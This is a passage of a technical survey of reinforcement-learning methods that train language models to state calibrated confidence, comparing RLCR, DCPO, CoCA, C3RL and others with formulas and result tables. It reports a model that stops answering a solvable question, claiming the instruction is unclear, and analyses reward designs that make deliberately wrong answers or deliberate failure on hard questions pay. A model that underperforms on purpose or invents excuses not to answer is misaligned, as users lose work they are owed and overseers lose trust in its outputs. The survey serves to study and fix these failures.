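SaySelf, a 2024 method that predates RLCR, has no separate reward for correct answers. As Tan and colleagues describe it, SaySelf first fine-tunes a model using the rate at which its answers are right, then applies reinforcement learning with a Brier-based reward. Under a pure Brier reward, a model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right earns $-p(1-p)$ on average. This is lowest at $p = 1/2$ and rises to 0 at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. Small training steps should therefore make the model more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on questions it usually gets wrong.

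Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, trained two models with this reward on mathematics, science and logic questions. The accuracy of the smaller one, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fell from 37.2% to 13.1% on held-out questions of the same kinds and from 59.6% to 37.4% on MMLU. The larger one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, improved from 45.3% to 55.0% on the kinds of questions it was trained on, compared with 66.6% after ordinary RLVR. But with this reward, its accuracy fell from 46.1% to 34.1% on three tests with images, which it had not trained on.

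On those image tests, the same model had an AUROC of 0.78, the highest of any method that Yang and colleagues tried. That figure probably overstates how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 is very easy to rank below a right answer, so a model that often gives such answers can have an excellent AUROC.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, produced the same failure by training a model for correctness first and then for confidence alone. The model's responses became much shorter during the second stage. One question gave tan α = 2 and asked for (sin α + cos α)/(sin α − 3 cos α), which is −3. The model stated a confidence of 0.005 and replied that it could not give an answer because the instruction was unclear.

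Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, also rewarded only confidence. To protect the model's answers, they treated each answer as fixed once written and applied the reward only to the confidence tokens that followed. The reward is a log score, clipped at both ends. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with proximal policy optimization, the older algorithm on which GRPO is based.

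On TriviaQA, accuracy stayed at 63.1%, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, trained the same way, ended with AUROC between 0.86 and 0.91. Their ECE varied more, from 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B.

Damani and colleagues' masked version of confidence-only training also did not train the answers, yet its AUROC on HotpotQA was only 0.53. Rewarding Doubt shows that a model can learn to rank its answers well without learning to answer at the same time. The masked version probably did worse because Damani and colleagues began with an RLVR model that already stated nearly 100% confidence on everything, while Bani-Harouni and colleagues began with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. However, the two experiments also used different questions, scoring rules and algorithms.

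Bani-Harouni and colleagues then tested the TriviaQA-trained model on two multiple-choice sets, CommonsenseQA and MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions:

| Test | Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Model before training | 68.6% | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| CommonsenseQA | Trained probe | 71.1% | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| CommonsenseQA | Rewarding Doubt | 71.6% | 0.64 | 0.29 |
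| MedQA | Model before training | 50.7% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| MedQA | Trained probe | 50.5% | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| MedQA | Rewarding Doubt | 51.6% | 0.66 | 0.11 |

The probe had matched Rewarding Doubt's ECE on TriviaQA, but its ranking on the new tests was close to chance, like that of the classifiers and probe that Damani and colleagues tried.

The model trained in Rewarding Doubt still ranked its answers by confidence fairly well in new domains, but its overall level of confidence did not carry over. On CommonsenseQA, it got 71.6% of answers right and had an ECE of 0.29. Stating 100% confidence on every answer would have given an ECE of 0.28, so overconfidence alone can't explain the result. The model was probably too cautious on this easy test, as RLCR was. The large fall in ECE on MedQA is less impressive than it looks, because a constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.02.

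The improvement in confidence also carried over to a different format. QAMPARI questions have many right answers, and the model states a confidence for each answer. Training on TriviaQA, without any questions of this kind, lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.18 and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.66.

### The claim that accuracy and calibration conflict

Rewarding Doubt isn't designed to improve a model's answers. Developers of reasoning models usually want better answers as well as better calibration, but Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward like RLCR's can't improve both without a tradeoff. They present a proof that, in an overconfident model, the training step that most improves accuracy partly opposes the step that most improves calibration.

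For a given question, let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the confidence that goes with the response. The model's accuracy is the average of $R$ over its possible responses, and its overall confidence $c$ is the average of $\phi$. A loss $\ell$ measures how far $c$ is from the accuracy. Ma and colleagues assume that right responses tend to have higher confidence, so the covariance of $R$ and $\phi$ is positive. They then derive

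$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

The left side is the inner product of the two directions of improvement, where a step's length is measured by how much it changes the model's distribution over responses. In an overconfident model, raising $c$ increases the loss, so $\partial\ell/\partial c$ is positive and the inner product is negative.

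Suppose half of a model's responses are right and have a confidence of 0.95, and the other half are wrong and have a confidence of 0.85. Average confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.50. The model could lower its average confidence by producing more of the 0.85 responses, but all of those are wrong.

The derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target, so it leaves out most of what happens when accuracy changes. If training raises accuracy in the example to 0.60, average confidence rises only slightly, to 0.91, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31 and calibration improves. With a squared loss, accounting for the change in accuracy removes the conflict in every overconfident model, because $\text{Cov}(R,\phi)$ cannot exceed the variance of $R$.

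RLCR scores each response against its own outcome, so it doesn't compare averages either. In the example, the Brier penalty subtracts 0.0025 from the reward for a right response and 0.7225 from the reward for a wrong one. The penalty therefore works in the same direction as the reward for correctness, and the two oppose each other only when confidence is below 1/2.

Any loss of accuracy under RLCR should therefore appear mainly on hard questions, where its incentive to answer correctly is weakest. Ma and colleagues' own results fit that better than they fit a general conflict. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and compared RLCR with plain GRPO:

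| Test | GRPO accuracy | RLCR accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 90.2% | −0.2 |
| AMC23 | 76.1% | 75.0% | −1.1 |
| AMC24 | 63.9% | 60.5% | −3.4 |
| AIME24 | 42.5% | 32.8% | −9.7 |
| AIME25 | 29.2% | 24.1% | −5.1 |

The two AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so the last two differences are uncertain, but the pattern is the same in a separate programming experiment. RLCR lost 5.3 and 3.0 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench, where GRPO solved about 30% of the problems, and 1.3 points on HumanEval+, where GRPO solved 94%.

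Average accuracy on mathematics was 60.4% with GRPO and 56.5% with RLCR, but the size of this gap also depends on the baseline. When Ma and colleagues asked the GRPO model to state its confidence as well, its accuracy dropped to 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR. However, the GRPO model had not been trained to state its confidence and the RLCR model had, so the 3.9-point gap is probably closer to the accuracy lost by using RLCR.

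### What RLCR costs in accuracy

On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model was almost as accurate as their RLVR model. Later papers allow the same comparison on other training tasks. Each row of the table compares two models from the same paper, tested on the same kind of questions they were trained on.

| Source | Model | Training questions | RLVR | RLCR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
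| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | −1.6 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |
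| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Code | 51.4% | 48.2% | −3.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mathematics, science and logic | 66.6% | 65.1% | −1.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics, science and logic | 45.9% | 43.3% | −2.6 |

RLCR is less accurate in all nine rows. Some of the differences could individually be due to chance, but it is hard to explain nine in the same direction that way. The typical loss is about two points, and the one large loss is on a Llama model. All but the first row come from researchers proposing a competitor to RLCR, who may have spent less effort tuning RLCR. Even so, the results suggest a small loss in accuracy rather than none.

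### Separate rewards for separate words

Ma and colleagues' remedy is DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. GRPO computes one advantage for correctness, applied only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and another for confidence, applied only to the confidence tokens. Unlike in Rewarding Doubt, the model learns to answer and to state its confidence at the same time.

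The target confidence is a weighted average of the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right responses in the group, which is a steadier signal than a single outcome. If two of eight responses are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.625 for a right response and 0.125 for a wrong one. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target.

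DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mostly in accuracy. On the five mathematics sets, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy, against 60.4% for GRPO and 56.5% for RLCR. Its ECE was 0.128, only slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. The results for code were similar, with 51.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.175 for DCPO, against 48.2% and 0.186 for RLCR. For their main results, Ma and colleagues tested each model only in the subject it was trained on, so these results don't measure transfer.

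Removing the response's own outcome from the target raised average ECE to 0.209. Removing the group's success rate instead gave an ECE of 0.138, but accuracy fell to 58.7%. The most relevant test of their theory removed the separation between the two rewards, which lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258. This is good evidence that separation helps DCPO, but weaker evidence about RLCR, because DCPO's confidence reward is an absolute error and RLCR's is a Brier penalty.

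*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* trains the confidence value with ordinary regression instead of reinforcement learning. Its method computes confidence from token probabilities, so the value is a smooth function of the model's weights and regression can move it directly towards the target. Under RLCR, by contrast, the model has to write a particular number before it can learn how well that number scores. The regression method still uses reinforcement learning to train the text, with one reward for the answer and another for the written analysis of confidence. The reward for the analysis is 1 minus the squared gap between the confidence and its target, or 0 if the response doesn't follow the required format.

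### Stating confidence before the answer

Li and colleagues also use separate rewards, but in their method, CoCA (co-optimized confidence and answers), the model states its confidence $c$ before solving the problem. The confidence is therefore a forecast of success and can't reflect mistakes the model makes later. Every response in a group has the same target, the group's success rate $\hat{p}$, and the confidence reward is $-(c-\hat{p})^2$.

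CoCA's practical advantage is speed, since its confidence is available after about 10 tokens. In Li and colleagues' runs of RLCR, it took about 840 tokens on mathematics, 209 on code and 122 on factual questions. A system could use an early confidence estimate to send a hard question to a larger model before the small one starts answering.

Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct were trained on mathematics only and tested on mathematics, code and factual questions (SimpleQA and TriviaQA). The table compares the trained models with the original ones, and their accuracy with that of RLVR.

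| Size | Test | RLVR accuracy | CoCA accuracy | AUROC, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Mathematics | 39.4% | 36.9% | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.77, 0.09 |
| 1.5B | Code | 57.2% | 46.7% | 0.53, 0.72 | 0.41, 0.09 |
| 1.5B | Factual | 19.8% | 18.9% | 0.53, 0.71 | 0.72, 0.09 |
| 3B | Mathematics | 46.5% | 44.9% | 0.54, 0.88 | 0.54, 0.09 |
| 3B | Code | 69.0% | 67.4% | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.30, 0.28 |
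| 3B | Factual | 26.0% | 24.7% | 0.57, 0.73 | 0.66, 0.14 |
| 7B | Mathematics | 50.2% | 47.9% | 0.61, 0.71 | 0.52, 0.10 |
| 7B | Code | 76.6% | 76.6% | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.22, 0.16 |
| 7B | Factual | 31.4% | 28.9% | 0.63, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.26 |

The ranking of answers by confidence transferred well at all three model sizes. An AUROC of about 0.7 on code and factual questions is better than most of the RLCR results after mathematics training, although the tests differ. The level of confidence transferred less consistently. Calibration was excellent at 1.5B, but the 3B model's ECE on code hardly improved, and the 7B model still had an ECE of 0.26 on factual questions.

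CoCA also lowered accuracy in eight of the nine rows, usually by one to three points. The smallest model lost more than ten points on code. Separate rewards were evidently not enough to preserve accuracy.

Li and colleagues compared their separate rewards with a combined version that applied both rewards to the whole response. The combined version was more accurate on mathematics (52.8% against 49.9%) and practically the same on code and factual questions, although Ma and colleagues' theory predicts that it should be less accurate. It was also slightly better calibrated on mathematics (ECE 0.09 against 0.12). Separate rewards improved confidence on code (AUROC 0.74 against 0.52, ECE 0.15 against 0.23) but made little difference on factual questions.

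The two ablations therefore give conflicting results on whether separating the rewards protects accuracy. This may be partly because the model states its confidence before any reasoning in CoCA and at the end in DCPO. The ablations support the idea that separate rewards give the confidence tokens a cleaner signal, but they don't show that combined rewards generally damage reasoning.

Comparing CoCA with RLCR shows how much a model gains by looking at its own solution. On mathematics, RLCR's AUROC was 0.85 and CoCA's was 0.73, as one would expect if a model can notice weaknesses in its work, though Li and colleagues call such differences small. RLCR lost this advantage on code and factual questions, where it scored 0.67 on both, against 0.74 and 0.70 for CoCA, so what the model had learned to look for in mathematical solutions was of little use there.

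### A threshold instead of a score

Yang and colleagues' method, C3RL (correctness and confidence calibration reinforcement learning), is sometimes grouped with those that separate the two signals, but it adds everything into one reward. Before training, the original model answers each question ten times. The reward for a response then has three parts:

- 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
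- A bonus of $\beta$ if the confidence is on the correct side of a threshold, and a penalty of $\beta$ if it isn't. Confidence runs from 1 to 10, and anything above 5 counts as certain.
- A bonus of $\alpha$ for solving a question that the original model failed all ten times, and a penalty of $\alpha$ for failing one that it solved all ten times.

The confidence part of the reward isn't a proper scoring rule. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, it gets $\beta(2p-1)$ on average for stating any number above 5 and $\beta(1-2p)$ for stating any other. It therefore maximizes its reward by stating a number above 5 ("certain") whenever $p$ exceeds 1/2, but it gets the same reward for 6 as for 10. When $p$ is below 1/2, the model can get $p + \beta(1-2p)$ from the first two parts of the reward, which rises with $p$ only if $\beta$ is less than 1/2. With a larger $\beta$, the model would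 get more reward on hard questions by failing on purpose, although the bonus $\alpha$ raises this limit on $\beta$ for the very hardest questions.

Yang and colleagues say that RLCR's Brier penalty drives models to state either total confidence or none, while their own threshold reward teaches finer distinctions. Ma and colleagues also saw RLCR's confidences collapse towards the extremes. The cause must lie in how training proceeds, not in the reward formulas, because the Brier score is best when stated confidence equals the true probability, and the threshold reward makes no distinction finer than yes or no.

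C3RL's results vary by model. All the tests in this table are outside the training data. The last row averages three sets of image questions, although the training questions were text.

| Model | Test | RLCR accuracy | C3RL accuracy | RLCR AUROC | C3RL AUROC | RLCR ECE | C3RL ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | AGIEval | 34.4% | 37.3% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
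| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AGIEval | 57.5% | 57.8% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMLU | 70.7% | 71.4% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image tests | 51.3% | 53.3% | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

With Qwen, C3RL has a lower ECE than RLCR on every test. With Llama, its ECE is much higher than RLCR's on AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions, but lower on MMLU. On the kinds of question the Llama model was trained on, C3RL's ECE was 0.14, twice RLCR's 0.07, but its accuracy was 49.1%, higher than even RLVR's 45.9%. C3RL seems to favour accuracy more than RLCR does, sometimes with worse calibration as a result.

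It is also unclear whether the third part of the reward improves calibration. Removing it raised the Qwen model's ECE on both AGIEval and MMLU but lowered the Llama model's on both.

### Training for thresholds that vary

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with the rewards they derived from exams that penalize wrong answers. They report that on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model's log-scale gain in the ratio of accuracy to hallucination was 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. They also report that on SimpleQA, the trained model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer questions correctly.

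Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's skill at judging its own uncertainty transfers separately from its accuracy. The SimpleQA result is encouraging, because Damani and colleagues' mathematics-trained model was badly overconfident on the same questions. But a small model gets nearly all of SimpleQA wrong, so it could be well calibrated there by stating low confidence on every factual question. Low calibration error on this one test is therefore not enough to show that the model has the skill Wu and colleagues describe.

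Lee and Lee's version of the method did less well. It combines the confidences that a model states throughout its reasoning. After mathematics training, they averaged the results over six sets of reasoning and factual questions:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 43.5% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wu and colleagues' method | 47.0% | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
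| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.4% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wu and colleagues' method | 51.4% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

With Qwen3-8B, the method barely improved on the untrained model's ECE and made its ranking worse. This is a reason for caution about the transfer claim but doesn't refute it, because another team's version may differ from the original in important ways.

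### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, asks for two numbers, the model's confidence $c_a$ in its answer and its confidence $c_r$ in its reasoning. The reward starts from RLCR's and subtracts a second penalty:

$$R = z - (c_a - z)^2 - \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

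When the answer is right, the model loses reward for any difference between its confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for confidence in the reasoning. Only the answer is checked, so neither penalty depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

With both penalties in place, the best confidence is no longer the true probability. If the two weights are equal, with the value $\lambda$, working out the maximum gives

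$$c_a = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda\,p(1-p)}, \qquad c_r = p\,c_a$$

When $\lambda = 1$ and a model has a 50% chance of being right, it gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.40 in its answer and 0.20 in its reasoning. RL-ARC therefore rewards some underconfidence. Lee and Lee don't present this as a feature, but it may help on unfamiliar questions, where models trained by RLCR tend to remain overconfident on average.

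Their results are consistent with this. They compared RL-ARC with RLCR on unfamiliar questions, using three models trained on mathematics and one trained on HotpotQA. ECE was lower with RL-ARC in all four cases, by 0.04 to 0.09. AUROC was unchanged in three and rose only for Qwen3-8B, from 0.66 to 0.69. In most cases, RL-ARC improved the level of confidence without improving the ranking, as a general reduction in confidence would.

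An ablation with Qwen2.5-7B is consistent with this. Using only the penalty on wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.15, compared with 0.16 for the full method. Using only the penalty on right answers gave 0.21, no better than RLCR. However, when only wrong answers are penalized, the best reasoning confidence is always 0, so an ideal model would learn nothing from stating it.

RL-ARC keeps more accuracy than RLCR. On mathematics, its accuracy was 0.3 points below RLVR's with Qwen2.5-7B, 0.5 points below with Qwen3-8B and 2.8 points below with the distilled Llama model. RLCR was 7.4 points below RLVR with that Llama model.

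Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback differs more from RLCR because it aims to match stated confidence to the model's intrinsic confidence rather than to correctness. A model with high intrinsic confidence in a wrong answer could state 0.95 and still meet this aim.

### Why the results can't be ranked

The table gives the main result for DCPO and for each method that its inventors tested outside the training subject. "Before" means the same model before confidence training. Accuracy is measured on the training subject and compared with RLVR, except for Rewarding Doubt, which is compared with the original model.

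| Method | Model and training questions | Accuracy | Unfamiliar test | AUROC, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt (Bani-Harouni and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 63.1%, was 63.1% | MedQA | 0.51, 0.66 | 0.45, 0.11 |
| DCPO (Ma and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.8%, RLVR 60.4% | None in the main results | – | – |
| CoCA (Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 47.9%, RLVR 50.2% | SimpleQA and TriviaQA | 0.63, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.26 |
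| C3RL (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mathematics, science and logic | 64.4%, RLVR 66.6% | MMLU | 0.59, 0.65 | 0.19, 0.09 |
| RL-ARC (Lee and Lee) | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.5%, RLVR 56.9% | Six reasoning and factual sets | 0.53, 0.54 | 0.49, 0.16 |

The last column does not show that C3RL is the best method, because the tests differ in difficulty. MMLU is a fairly easy test for C3RL's model, whose ECE was already 0.19 before training. CoCA's ECE includes SimpleQA, which is among the hardest tests for any small model.

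Several teams have trained RLCR, and their results show how much the set-up matters. Lee and Lee applied it to a 7B Qwen2.5 model, using mathematics questions, and report an AUROC of 0.58. Li and colleagues report 0.85, though they also used a 7B model from the same family, took questions from the same collection, and tested on overlapping sets of mathematics problems. That difference is larger than nearly any difference between methods within a single paper.

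Prompts can have an equally large effect. Li and colleagues' 3B model, trained by RLVR, solved 69.0% of the coding problems when it only had to answer, but 34.6% when it also had to state a confidence. Training length matters too. Their 7B CoCA model solved 49.9% of the mathematics problems after half an epoch and 47.9% after a full one, a drop about as large as the amount by which RLCR typically reduces accuracy.

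The papers also grade answers differently. On CommonsenseQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues required an exact match, while Damani and colleagues had another language model judge the answers. On TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted any answer whose word-overlap score exceeded 0.5. More lenient grading raises measured accuracy, which makes an underconfident model look worse calibrated and an overconfident one look better calibrated.

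Even ECE isn't the same measure in every paper. Yang and colleagues give a formula with bins of 20 answers each. In a bin that small, the share of right answers differs from the true probability by chance, on average by about 0.09 when that probability is 50% and 0.07 when it is 80%. If they followed this formula, a perfectly calibrated model would still score about 0.07 to 0.09. C3RL's 0.09 on MMLU might then be close to ideal, while the 0.02 that Bani-Harouni and colleagues report on TriviaQA would be practically impossible to achieve with bins of 20.

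A fair comparison of these methods needs the same model, training questions, grader and way of computing ECE. Wang and colleagues have trained models with RLCR, DCPO, CoCA, C3RL and Rewarding Doubt in a set-up of this kind.

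## How training dynamics limit the confidence a model learns

RLCR's reward is proper, meaning it is highest on average when stated confidence equals the chance of being right. Yet some models trained with it still output just a few high confidence values. Two features of training can cause this. GRPO can distort the reward when converting it into updates, and the model can learn only from confidence values it outputs during training.

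### How GRPO's division causes overconfidence

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation in models that predict uncertain events, such as the result of a biology experiment. Every response in a group predicts the same event, so all the rewards depend on one outcome.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is minus the Brier score.

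| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, no division | Advantage of 0.9, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.40 |

The overconfident prediction, 0.9, wins more often than it loses, but its losses are four times as large. Without the division, its average advantage is therefore negative, and training makes it rarer. The division puts wins and losses on the same scale, so the more frequent wins outweigh the losses and training favours 0.9.

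The same thing happens in larger groups. Bereket and Leskovec show that the expected advantage of a prediction $c$ is approximately

$$\frac{p\,\bigl(r(c,1)-\mu_1\bigr)}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1-p)\,\bigl(r(c,0)-\mu_0\bigr)}{\sigma_0}$$

where $p$ is the true probability, $r(c,1)$ and $r(c,0)$ are the rewards if the event does and doesn't happen, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards in each case. The correct advantage has no $\sigma_1$ or $\sigma_0$. Once the predictions gather above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ becomes larger than $\sigma_1$, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

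If the predictions lie close together, it is possible to work out where this leads. Under the Brier reward, raising $c$ slightly changes the reward at a rate of $2(1-c)$ if the event happens and $-2c$ if it doesn't. Without the division, the average push on confidence is

$$2p(1-c) - 2(1-p)c = 2(p-c)$$

which is zero at $c = p$. With a spread of $s$ among the predictions, $\sigma_1$ is about $2(1-c)s$ and $\sigma_0$ about $2cs$. Dividing by them leaves

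$$\frac{p}{s} - \frac{1-p}{s} = \frac{2p-1}{s}$$

The push no longer depends on the current confidence $c$. If the event is more likely than not, training raises the confidence until it reaches the top of the scale, as a penalty on absolute error would. The same cancellation occurs with every smooth proper reward, not only the Brier score, because the slopes have the form $(1-c)\,m(c)$ and $-c\,m(c)$, and the division removes both factors. Bereket and Leskovec expected the bias to extend to strictly proper rewards in general, but they trained models only with a log reward.

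Their simulation matches this prediction. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes", and trained a minimal model that chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. Under ordinary GRPO, the model ended up stating 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division.

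Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. On genes held out from training, GRPO had an ECE of 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, and an AUROC of 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. Two other algorithms that don't divide, proximal policy optimization and REINFORCE leave-one-out, also had an ECE of 0.04. The share of predictions on the correct side of 0.5 was almost the same for all four methods (67% or 68%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the miscalibration. The comparison somewhat exaggerates what a careful developer would see, because GRPO was evaluated at the same late point as the other algorithms, although its reward on validation questions had begun to fall much earlier.

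### What this means for RLCR

Damani and colleagues left out the division, following earlier work on forecasting by Turtel and colleagues, because doing so might help the model learn from examples where its confidence is extremely wrong. The calculation above supports this, because the division shrinks exactly the large penalties that such examples produce. They don't report a version of RLCR with the division, so its effect on their results is unknown.

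The effect is probably weaker in RLCR than in forecasting. Each response in an RLCR group has its own answer, so some may be right and others wrong. The same standard deviation then applies to both, so the penalties for wrong responses don't shrink relative to the rest. The distortion returns when all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong, because they share an outcome, as in forecasting.

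Wang and colleagues include division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards in their GRPO formula, but their RLCR runs use dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The distortion from the division would be strongest in those groups, so the overconfidence in their results probably has another cause.

Dynamic sampling may contribute to overconfidence on hard questions. On a question that a model solves 5% of the time, training skips about two groups out of three. Every group that remains contains at least one right answer out of eight, so its success rate is at least 12.5%. The model is therefore rarely trained on questions where it should state a confidence near 0. This follows from the procedure, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

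### Confidence before training

Wang and colleagues measured the confidence that models state before any calibration training by sampling ten responses to each question in a large collection of mathematics problems. They tested the small open models Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. In all three, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers had nearly the same high confidence as right ones. Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution the model's confidence prior.

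A narrow starting distribution slows learning because reinforcement learning adjusts each confidence value in proportion to how often the model states it. To derive this, Wang and colleagues treat the choice of confidence as a choice among $K$ values $c_1, \dots, c_K$. The model gives each value a score $\eta_i$ and states it with probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, stating $c_i$ earns an expected calibration reward of

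$$u_i = -\left[\,p(1-p) + (c_i - p)^2\,\right]$$

and the model's average reward is $J = \sum_i \pi_i u_i$. Raising the score $\eta_i$ increases $\pi_i$ at a rate of $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and lowers every other $\pi_j$ at a rate of $\pi_i\pi_j$. Adding up the effects on $J$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

The term in brackets is how much better $c_i$ is than the model's average choice. The score for $c_i$ barely changes if $\pi_i$ is close to 0, however good $c_i$ is.

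Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and a model states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.30 in the other 1%. The expected reward is −0.63 for stating 0.95 and −0.21 for stating 0.30, so the honest value, 0.30, is much better. But the gradient for the model's score for 0.30 is only 0.01 × 0.42 ≈ 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.106, about 25 times larger. In a group of eight responses, 0.30 doesn't appear 92% of the time, and those groups provide no evidence that it would have earned more.

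The gradient is small but never zero, so the result is about how quickly a model learns to state a rare value. In the two-value example, a value the model initially states 0.1% of the time takes roughly ten times as long to become common as one it states 1% of the time. The derivation treats each situation separately, but in a real model the same weights produce the confidence on every question, so learning to state 0.30 on one question may make it more common on others.

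Wang and colleagues also calculate how much missing confidence values worsen the Brier score. If the closest confidence the model states is a distance $d$ from $p$, its expected Brier score is at least $p(1-p) + d^2$. For the answer with a 30% chance of being correct, a model that never states a confidence below 0.8 scores at least 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46, compared with 0.21 for a model that states 0.3.

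### What RLCR changed in Qwen3-8B

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14 during training, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models had lowered their confidence overall without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The finished RLCR model's average AUROC on mathematics benchmarks was 0.10 above the original model's, so it did learn to rank its answers better. Wang and colleagues don't explain why it looks better on benchmarks than in the training curves. If the curves come from the filtered training batches, every question has both right and wrong responses. The model then has to tell good attempts from bad ones on moderately hard questions, which is more difficult than recognizing that an olympiad problem is harder than a school exercise.

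The RLCR model still lowers its confidence too little when questions get harder. Wang and colleagues report that between MATH-500 and MinervaMath, its accuracy fell by 39.1 percentage points, from 90.8% to 51.75%, while its mean confidence fell by only 9.7 points. The other results imply that its mean confidence was about 84% on MATH-500 and 75% on MinervaMath, so it was slightly too cautious on the easier set and far too confident on the harder one. On held-out questions from the collection it had trained on, its ECE was only 0.05.

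The RLCR model's stated confidence also remained concentrated on a few values, with the three most common accounting for about two-thirds of its responses. Wang and colleagues measure variety by the effective number of values, which equals $n$ if the model uses $n$ values equally often and is lower if it favours some of them. For RLCR this number was about 7, out of 101 possible values.

### Why Qwen2.5-7B learned a wider range

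Damani and colleagues report a very different distribution for their RLCR model, which they trained from Qwen2.5-7B. On HotpotQA, the model's confidence spanned the whole range from 0 to 1, with many responses between 0.4 and 0.8, and accuracy rose closely in line with confidence.

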